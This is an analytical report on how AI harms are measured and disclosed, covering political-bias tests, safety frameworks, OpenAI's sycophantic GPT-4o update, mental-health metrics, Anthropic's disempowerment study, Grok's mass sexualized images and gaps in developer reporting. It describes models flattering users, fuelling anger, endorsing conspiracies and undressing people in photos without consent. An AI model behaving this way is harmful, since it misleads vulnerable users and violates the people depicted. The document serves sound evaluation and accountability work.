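The American government also set a political standard for its suppliers. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It allowed suppliers to show compliance partly by disclosing evaluations, and two large developers published tests of political bias within four months. The timing suggests a connection, but both companies had other reasons to worry about seeming partisan.

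OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from several political positions and with different degrees of emotion. A model grades the replies for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed any sign of bias. Even at that rate, a billion replies a day could include up to 100,000 biased ones.

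Anthropic followed in November with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and one in favour of its Republican counterpart. A grader checks whether the model made an equal effort on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the comparison and graded it mostly with its own model, but it published the method and data, so competitors could check the comparison.

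Both tests measure how a model talks about politics. Neither would detect the fault in the British career experiment, where the model steered poorer teenagers towards lower-paid work without expressing a political view. A model could therefore score very well on political neutrality while treating people unequally.

The executive order's two requirements can also conflict. If one party's claim about vaccines is false, a truth-seeking model should argue against it, but doing so may lower its score on a test of equal effort for both sides. Test designers can avoid the worst cases by choosing topics on which reasonable people disagree. Someone still has to choose those topics, and under the order the government of the day is the customer that judges the result.

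### The White House accord

American policy moved from procurement rules to voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

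The order is a little awkward because the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. That may not matter much if the auditors start work in February, and the content of the standards matters more. Auditors could catch lapses like Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' conversations. But if they only check whether a company followed its own procedures, as in Anthropic's planned outside reviews, they won't examine which harms those procedures leave out.

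### The argument that frameworks make models secure, not safe

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, November 2026) applies a similar criticism to the whole system of frontier frameworks and the laws based on them. It argues that they enforce a boundary drawn by the model's owner (security) but do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society (safety).

Singhal takes both definitions from older fields. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the product-safety guide, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. In computer security, a policy divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a security mechanism is whatever enforces the policy. Singhal draws three contrasts:

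| Contrast | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: the standard one measures against | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy that the owner writes |
| Scope: what one examines | The whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse | The boundaries in the policy, often around one component |
| End state: when one can stop | When society tolerates the remaining risk, subject to reassessment | Never finally, because attackers adapt; the owner decides what is good enough |

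Singhal argues that the frameworks resemble security on all three points. Developers write the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. They mostly examine the model and the controls around it. Even for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is harm to the public, they measure what the model can do and how tightly they contain it. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal also cites the British institute's new name as an open admission of the shift.

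Singhal illustrates the difference with an analogy about guns, developed from the philosopher Bruno Latour. A gun is secure in a locked cabinet that only its owner can open. Whether people get shot also depends on the owner, and on the laws, training and customs that govern owners. Similarly, a model could stay within every limit its developer set, and a hospital or employer could still hurt people by using it carelessly.

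Singhal doubts that better limits would close this gap. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. AI agents that pass work to other agents without independent checks can form such a system. Each new safeguard also adds complexity, which may create new ways to fail.

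The "conscience" in the title is the judgement that developers train into a model. People supply the data, rank the answers, write the principles and set the thresholds. When the model does something unexpected, they say it has "gone rogue" and try to fix the model instead of examining the decisions that led to the behaviour. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made which decisions, and wants developers that keep their methods closed to have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm.

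The strongest reply, which Singhal also raises, is that frameworks already consider how people will use a model, estimate the harm that remains after safeguards, and assign responsibility within the company. Measuring capabilities is also a sensible start, because a model that can't help with a weapon doesn't need elaborate controls on its users. Singhal accepts this, along with the need for safeguards on models, but objects that the developer still chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges the results. Singhal's argument is about what the frameworks establish, and it doesn't settle how well they work.

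Singhal's first contrast is the most convincing, and Zero Energy is a good example of it. The government's institute built the test independently, but it judged the risk by OpenAI's standard, concluding that the result supported the company's "Critical" rating as the company had defined it. No public body had said how much extra risk of cyberattack Britain should accept in return for the model's benefits.

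The contrast in scope is less sharp than Singhal suggests. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the EU's code both cover a model's abilities and the harm that might follow from them. The claim that legislation reinforces the developers' control also fits California better than Europe, where the AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk that the company considers acceptable.

Safety in Singhal's sense is also much harder to demonstrate. Aviation regulators can require that an airliner's systems fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have decades of data on parts that fail in known ways. Frontier models have no agreed limit of this kind, and present tests could not show that a model met one. A government could at least state which losses it considers intolerable and ask its institute to measure progress towards preventing them. Britain would then have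 to decide again whether discrimination belongs on the list.

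## Mental health and sexual images: harms measured after release

Developers and governments choose most of their tests before a model reaches the public, but some tests exist because users encountered a harm first. OpenAI had no release test for flattery or emotional dependence until an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was reporting in its system cards how models behave in long conversations with distressed users.

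### The update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

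In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company described how it had checked the update.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
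| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none for releases |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. It went ahead with the release because users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer and commentator, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. That criticism is fair, but the testers' objection that the model seemed "slightly off" is hard to defend in a launch meeting when every metric looks good. A sycophancy score would have given them evidence to support it.

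The user trial was also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so if people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and score well in the trial.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to reflect a user's mood back), but OpenAI had not yet made this work part of its release process or tied the results to any decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. These promises are not part of its Preparedness Framework, whose criteria favour sudden, very large-scale harm.

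### Lawsuits and weekly estimates

Families have sued OpenAI over suicides. In a wrongful-death case involving an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. Such encouragement does not rule out harm, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and do harm in another. A lawsuit can reveal a whole conversation, which a benchmark score cannot, but it concerns one person and so cannot show how often such conversations occur.

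OpenAI published its own estimates of frequency on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Based on that total, the percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

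| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

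To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the warning signs and used a detection system to flag messages and users that seemed to match. The company acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to catch most real cases will also raise false alarms, and that small differences in method can change the results greatly. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, then with 800 million users, false alarms would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI published no error rates for the detector, so readers can't tell which effect is larger.

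More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, for example by writing ideal answers and rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to users in serious difficulty and agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, compared with the 50% expected if two people each approved half the replies at random. They were judging ChatGPT's replies, so their agreement doesn't support the estimates of how many users were unwell.

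OpenAI reported three measures of how much an updated GPT-5 had improved on psychosis and mania, and they differ widely:

- In real traffic, replies that broke its guidelines became 65% less common than with the August version.
- On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths.
- Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies than from the older GPT-4o.

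The automated test probably overstates the update's improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the new model and to track its progress. The clinicians' figure is the smallest of the three and depends least on OpenAI's own grading, though it has a different baseline.

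### What the 2026 system cards report

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm.

Early versions of these tests scored one reply at the end of a fixed conversation. By July 2026, OpenAI was also using a program to play a distressed user who responds to whatever the model writes, so that a conversation can get worse over many turns. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the percentage of replies in these simulations that complied with OpenAI's policies.

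| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor in all three areas, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest self-harm score in the table. OpenAI made the simulations deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. However, the score is based on individual replies rather than whole conversations. If a hard conversation had ten replies, each with an independent 14.4% chance of breaking the policy, 79% of such conversations would contain at least one bad reply. The true figure is probably lower because failures are likely to cluster in particular conversations, but it would still matter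 to parents.

In August, OpenAI replaced the default models in ChatGPT. The system card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the new version of Sol scored 90.1% on simulated self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway because bad replies had not increased in trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

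This decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements even when user trials look good. In its favour, the 2026 trials counted harmful replies, which is much better evidence than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new score was still above the 85.2% for the May version of the replaced model. But OpenAI has not published a score at which it would hold a model back, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

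The August card was also the first to include separate tests for users under 18. Sol complied with OpenAI's standards in 81% of hard cases about eating disorders, up from 64%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported gains on conversations in which only the conversation as a whole reveals that a user may intend self-harm or violence. This addresses a weakness of older benchmarks, which judged isolated questions.

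In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure only whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A model that recited a hotline number and changed the subject might pass while leaving a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The clinicians' ratings come closer to measuring help or harm, but the clinicians judged only the text of the replies and did not track what happened to the people who read them.

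### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Anthropic has studied a broader harm in its own users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* to have these effects.

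The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with malicious users and those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as a mild distortion of reality, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as a severe one. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

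| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

Some users sent Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, an average over all conversations understates the rate in those about relationships and lifestyle.

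Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so two people picking levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. A conversation that a human called moderate and Opus called severe counts as a match. The researchers also think they missed many people who came to regret a decision, since few would return to the same conversation to mention it.

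Their findings about user ratings are directly relevant to the GPT-4o episode. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. A company that relies on ratings will therefore tend to miss users who have been misled but are satisfied with the conversation.

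The researchers also checked a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer and helps to train Claude. On 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, selecting the answers the preference model favoured barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but it means the preference model did little to discourage such replies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them.

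### Why these counts need a comparison group

None of these figures shows that a chatbot made anyone worse. The estimate of 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania could reflect harm done by ChatGPT. It could also mean that people who are already unwell seek out ChatGPT, or that any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis. Some of these people may have got help sooner because of ChatGPT. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT.

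Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The cause of the rise is unclear. It occurred even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about ordinary mistakes, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

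Randomised trials are the best way to measure cause and effect. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to different kinds of chatbot use and compare their loneliness or dependence some weeks later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to such a trial of chatbots' psychosocial effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, so the method was available by the time of the faulty GPT-4o update.

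Such trials cannot settle whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate. Suppose 140 people in a million die by suicide each year without a chatbot, roughly the American rate, and that a chatbot adds one more death per million. A trial would need about 2.2 billion people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference. Researchers therefore have to study more common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts, and infer the effect on deaths. Ethics would also limit what they could ask vulnerable volunteers to do.

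Developers can more easily assign users at random to two versions of a model and compare the results, as OpenAI does before a launch. This can show whether a new version is worse than the old one, but not whether both are worse than no chatbot.

### The images Grok made

With sexual images of real people, causation is much simpler, because making and publishing the image without consent is itself a harm. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results from its public account on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of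 all kinds in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample and scaled up the result. Bouchaud (2026) made an earlier estimate for the research organisation AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

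| Estimate by | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in eleven days |

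The samples are so large that the differences owe more to definitions than to chance. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. CCDH's estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. These came from AI-assisted analysis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

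The totals also include some images that harmed nobody. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people will have asked for pictures of themselves, and others will have started from a beach photograph. Even if only one image in ten was both sexual and unwanted, there would still be more than 400,000 such images in about ten days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

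Outsiders could make these estimates only because Grok posted its images in public. Grok's app and website also let people generate images privately, and nobody outside the company can sample those. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research into sexualized images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem on the platform goes well beyond Grok. A company could therefore appear to have solved the problem by moving the feature out of public view.

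### How regulators and xAI responded

Conger and colleagues report that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* adds France, Australia and Brazil. Some governments, including Malaysia's, banned Grok, and some of the bans ended after xAI introduced safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). These authorities could ask whether the images broke existing law without having to establish that the model was unusually capable or that the harm was catastrophic.

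X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, although the restriction did not apply to the app or website. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing users is reasonable, but the model still needs to refuse these requests because it makes and publishes the pictures itself.

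xAI had a safety framework throughout. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that named two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Its successor, from xAI (2025), has the same two categories and carries the date 31 December, the day the surge began. It was written to comply with California's law, whose definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or enormous property losses in a single incident. Sexual images fall well outside that definition.

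A broad category such as malicious use protects people only if it comes with a relevant test and a consequence. xAI's framework arguably covered using AI to undress a stranger in a photograph, since that is malicious use in the ordinary sense. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, quotes one of the framework's deployment criteria, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. A model could meet that criterion and still produce such images on request.

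In June 2026, six months after its highly public failure over sexual images, xAI (2026) published another version that covers cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation that could cause large-scale harm. It adds that the company "may identify and assess other risks", which allows xAI to test for sexual images but does not require it to.

### Which tests were possible beforehand

Critics argue that developers should have found these harms before release. According to Fox News' *Grok AI scandal sparks global alarm over child safety*, more than 30 consumer groups had warned that Grok lacked proper safety testing before the American government approved it for official use. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o update that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use reveals subtle problems, such as changes in tone. It also says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal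 advice much more than a year earlier.

The developers' argument is weakest for Grok. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult, asked for a bikini, and seen within a minute whether Grok complied. Images of children may be illegal to create even for research, but testers could have limited themselves to checking whether Grok refused to undress adults. The demand was not a complete surprise either, since xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. A test could not have predicted the fourteenfold rise in images after Musk's post, or that there would be millions of them, but it could have shown that Grok would make such images.

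The case is nearly as strong for sycophancy. Researchers had shown by 2023 that training on human feedback can make models flatter people, as Sharma and colleagues note. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish or boasts about mediocre work, then compared the new version's answers with the old one's. This would have given the testers a measurement to support their unease, though it would not have shown how many people the flattery harmed.

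A test of psychosis and mania was harder to build, but possible. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in the company's new tests, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policies in only 27% of difficult mental-health cases and 51% of difficult cases about emotional reliance. OpenAI could not have had exactly these tests before launch, because it designed them around its models' known failures. But ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years, so OpenAI could have drawn similar cases from conversations with earlier models.

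OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a more systematic way to use old conversations. OpenAI removes the last reply from recent real conversations, has an unreleased model write a new one, and counts the bad replies. Across several releases, the predicted rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5 from the rates OpenAI later observed. The method can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, but harmful mental-health replies are common enough to measure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted they would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies.

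Replaying a conversation tests only one reply from the new model, after an older model has shaped the exchange. It can show how the new model treats someone who is already deluded or desperate, but not whether the new model would have led them there over several weeks, which matters for the suicide cases. Simulated users can cover longer conversations, but the conflicting self-harm results in August 2026 suggest that they don't always behave like real people in distress.

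The developers are right that some effects will appear only after months of use, among people unlike any simulated user. That is a reason to release a feature to a small group first, follow those users for longer than a few days, and decide in advance what result would end the trial. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would sometimes add an early testing phase with volunteers. But people who volunteer because they enjoy trying new models may not be those most at risk, so a random sample of users who agreed to be followed would be more informative.

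## Bias, environmental cost and labour in developers' reports

Some harms linked to AI, such as suicides and fake nude pictures, lead to lawsuits and news stories, but many of its other effects are harder to notice. A job applicant rarely learns that a model lowered her score, and residents of a town may not know how much of their water a data centre uses for AI. The public therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to report about them.

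*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much developers report, using what they published at the release of 186 models between 2018 and September 2025 and 248 sources that appeared after a release. Of these later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties (anyone other than the model's developer), 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained results from both. The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

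### How the study scored reports

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, with higher scores for more detail. The examples below are invented to illustrate the scores.

| Score | Bias | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a remark that fairness matters | Nothing |
| 1 | "We checked the model for gender bias", with no result | The type of chip and the length of training |
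| 2 | A score of 90% on a named benchmark, with little about the method | A total for training, with no explanation of where it comes from |
| 3 | The score, the method, and the test's assumptions and limits | The total and the full calculation |

A score of 1 can be more useful for energy than for bias. If a developer trained a model for 1,000 hours on 1,000 chips that each drew 700 watts, a reader can work out that the chips used about 700 megawatt-hours.

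The scoring was fairly consistent. When pairs of volunteers independently scored a sample of 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% of them.

The scale's main limit is that it measures how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a poor test. Reuel and colleagues warn, for example, that bias tests with only two genders leave out non-binary people. A score of 0 can also mean that the developer ran a test but did not publish it. The researchers reply that nobody can judge how good a test is if the developer has not described it, which is a good reason to start with disclosure.

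### What the reports left out

| Subject | What it covers | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stereotypes and harmful associations with social groups | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence and culturally offensive material | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups than for others | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
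| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected information | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | The cost of training and running a model | 54% | 164 |
| Labour | The pay and conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 92% | 0 |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. This comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a release report gets a 0 for every subject it omits, while a third-party study gets a score only for the subjects it covers. The study's quarterly figures imply that release reports alone averaged about 0.56 overall, but about 1.7 on the subjects they covered. Omitted subjects therefore account for a little over half of the gap between release reports and third-party evaluations, and less detailed coverage accounts for the rest.

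Labour had the worst coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned it in any detail, and the researchers found no third-party results on it.

Sensitive content had the best coverage. One interviewee, who works on evaluations at a university, said that companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputations. A chatbot that uses a racial slur makes an easier headline than one that gives slightly worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect.

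Companies that score well on catastrophic risk do not necessarily score well on the subjects in this study. Anthropic's safety framework ranked first among the twelve compared by Stelling and colleagues, but its release reports averaged 0.51 in this study, behind Google (1.30), Meta (1.18) and OpenAI (0.74). xAI scored 0 on all seven subjects.

Third parties provide some of the information that developers leave out, but they concentrate on popular models from the United States and China and have a small role before release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators whose work they cite.

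### The decline and one quarter that runs against it

Combining the quarterly figures gives these average scores for release reports:

| Period | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting may have declined partly because companies, which report less about energy than universities and nonprofits do, released a growing share of models. But individual companies also became less open. Meta published detailed bias tests with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions of bias with its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

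Despite the earlier decline, the average for all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter of the data, July to September 2025. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, but environmental reporting still fell, from 0.27 to 0.18.

Only 11 models came out in that quarter. Their average of 1.09 comes to 12 points in total, which four thorough reports could supply. That is too few models to show a recovery, but the result is a reason not to assume that bias reporting will keep falling. The evidence that environmental reporting has declined is much stronger.

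### Why the gaps exist

A subject may go unreported because nobody has a good way to test it, because only the developer has the data, or because the developer chooses not to publish. More research would help with the first problem, but the other two probably need rules or pressure from customers.

The interviews offer some evidence about which explanation fits which subject. Five of the ten interviewees worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through professional contacts and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends. The answers are informed opinions about the whole industry rather than ten companies' accounts of their own decisions.

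Privacy is the best example of a harm that has no reliable test. Testers can try to make a model repeat personal information from its training data, but if they get none, they may have used the wrong prompts. Whether a disclosure does any harm also depends on the context. A model can harmlessly give out a plumber's business number, but not an abuse victim's number to her former husband. Still, third parties produced 162 privacy results with imperfect methods, so developers could have reported more than they did.

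Reuel and colleagues also attribute the absence of reporting on labour to a lack of reliable methods, but this is less convincing. Counting workers and reporting their pay is not difficult, even if measuring psychological harm to moderators is. Reuel and colleagues themselves cite existing standards for this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A bigger obstacle is that developers and their contractors hold the records, which explains why outsiders have reported nothing.

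Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, suggests that developers could say more about labour if they wanted to. It has one paragraph about the people who rate and test Anthropic's models. The paragraph says that the company works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but it gives no wages, countries or numbers of workers. The card also spends 27 pages on the welfare of the model, a subject that may deserve the space but whose methods are far less settled than those for measuring wages.

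Developers leave out energy figures both because they lack data and because they choose not to publish. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes it hard for a small developer to estimate emissions. Google owns many of its data centres, so it has much less of an excuse. The high scores of 2022 also show that developers can report environmental costs when they want to. An interviewee from a company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad.

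The interviews suggest that companies' handling of bias is partly a matter of choice, as well as of method. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" it was "something we downplay". The remark is plausible because the interviews began in September 2025, two months after the American government's order against "woke AI". The same person said that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

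Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers that report problems in good faith, as well as standard templates and public tools for reporting energy use. Legal protection would do little for a company that fears embarrassment rather than a lawsuit, so a duty to disclose would probably work better for energy and labour.

### Energy and water figures since 2025

A few companies have published environmental figures after releasing their models. In the most detailed account, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Google's machines used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity to answer the median text prompt in the Gemini app, less than a television uses in nine seconds.

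The result depends heavily on what Google counted. The narrower approach of many earlier studies, which looks mainly at the AI chips while they are working, would have given a figure of 0.10 watt-hours. Google also included the rest of each computer, machines that stand idle in case demand rises, and overheads such as cooling. It left out training, users' own devices and the networks outside its control.

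| Company | Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 ml of water for the median text prompt | Training, and water used to generate electricity |
| OpenAI | 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 ml of water for an average ChatGPT query | Any explanation of the method |
| Mistral | 45 ml of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token reply | Energy use, and totals for all users |

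Mistral's figure for water use is about 170 times Google's. Mistral assessed the whole life cycle of its model, while Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, so the figures don't show which company's chatbot uses less. *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?*, a blog post from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives Mistral's report a B and says that OpenAI's figure cannot be compared with any other model's because OpenAI did not explain which model or what sort of query it meant.

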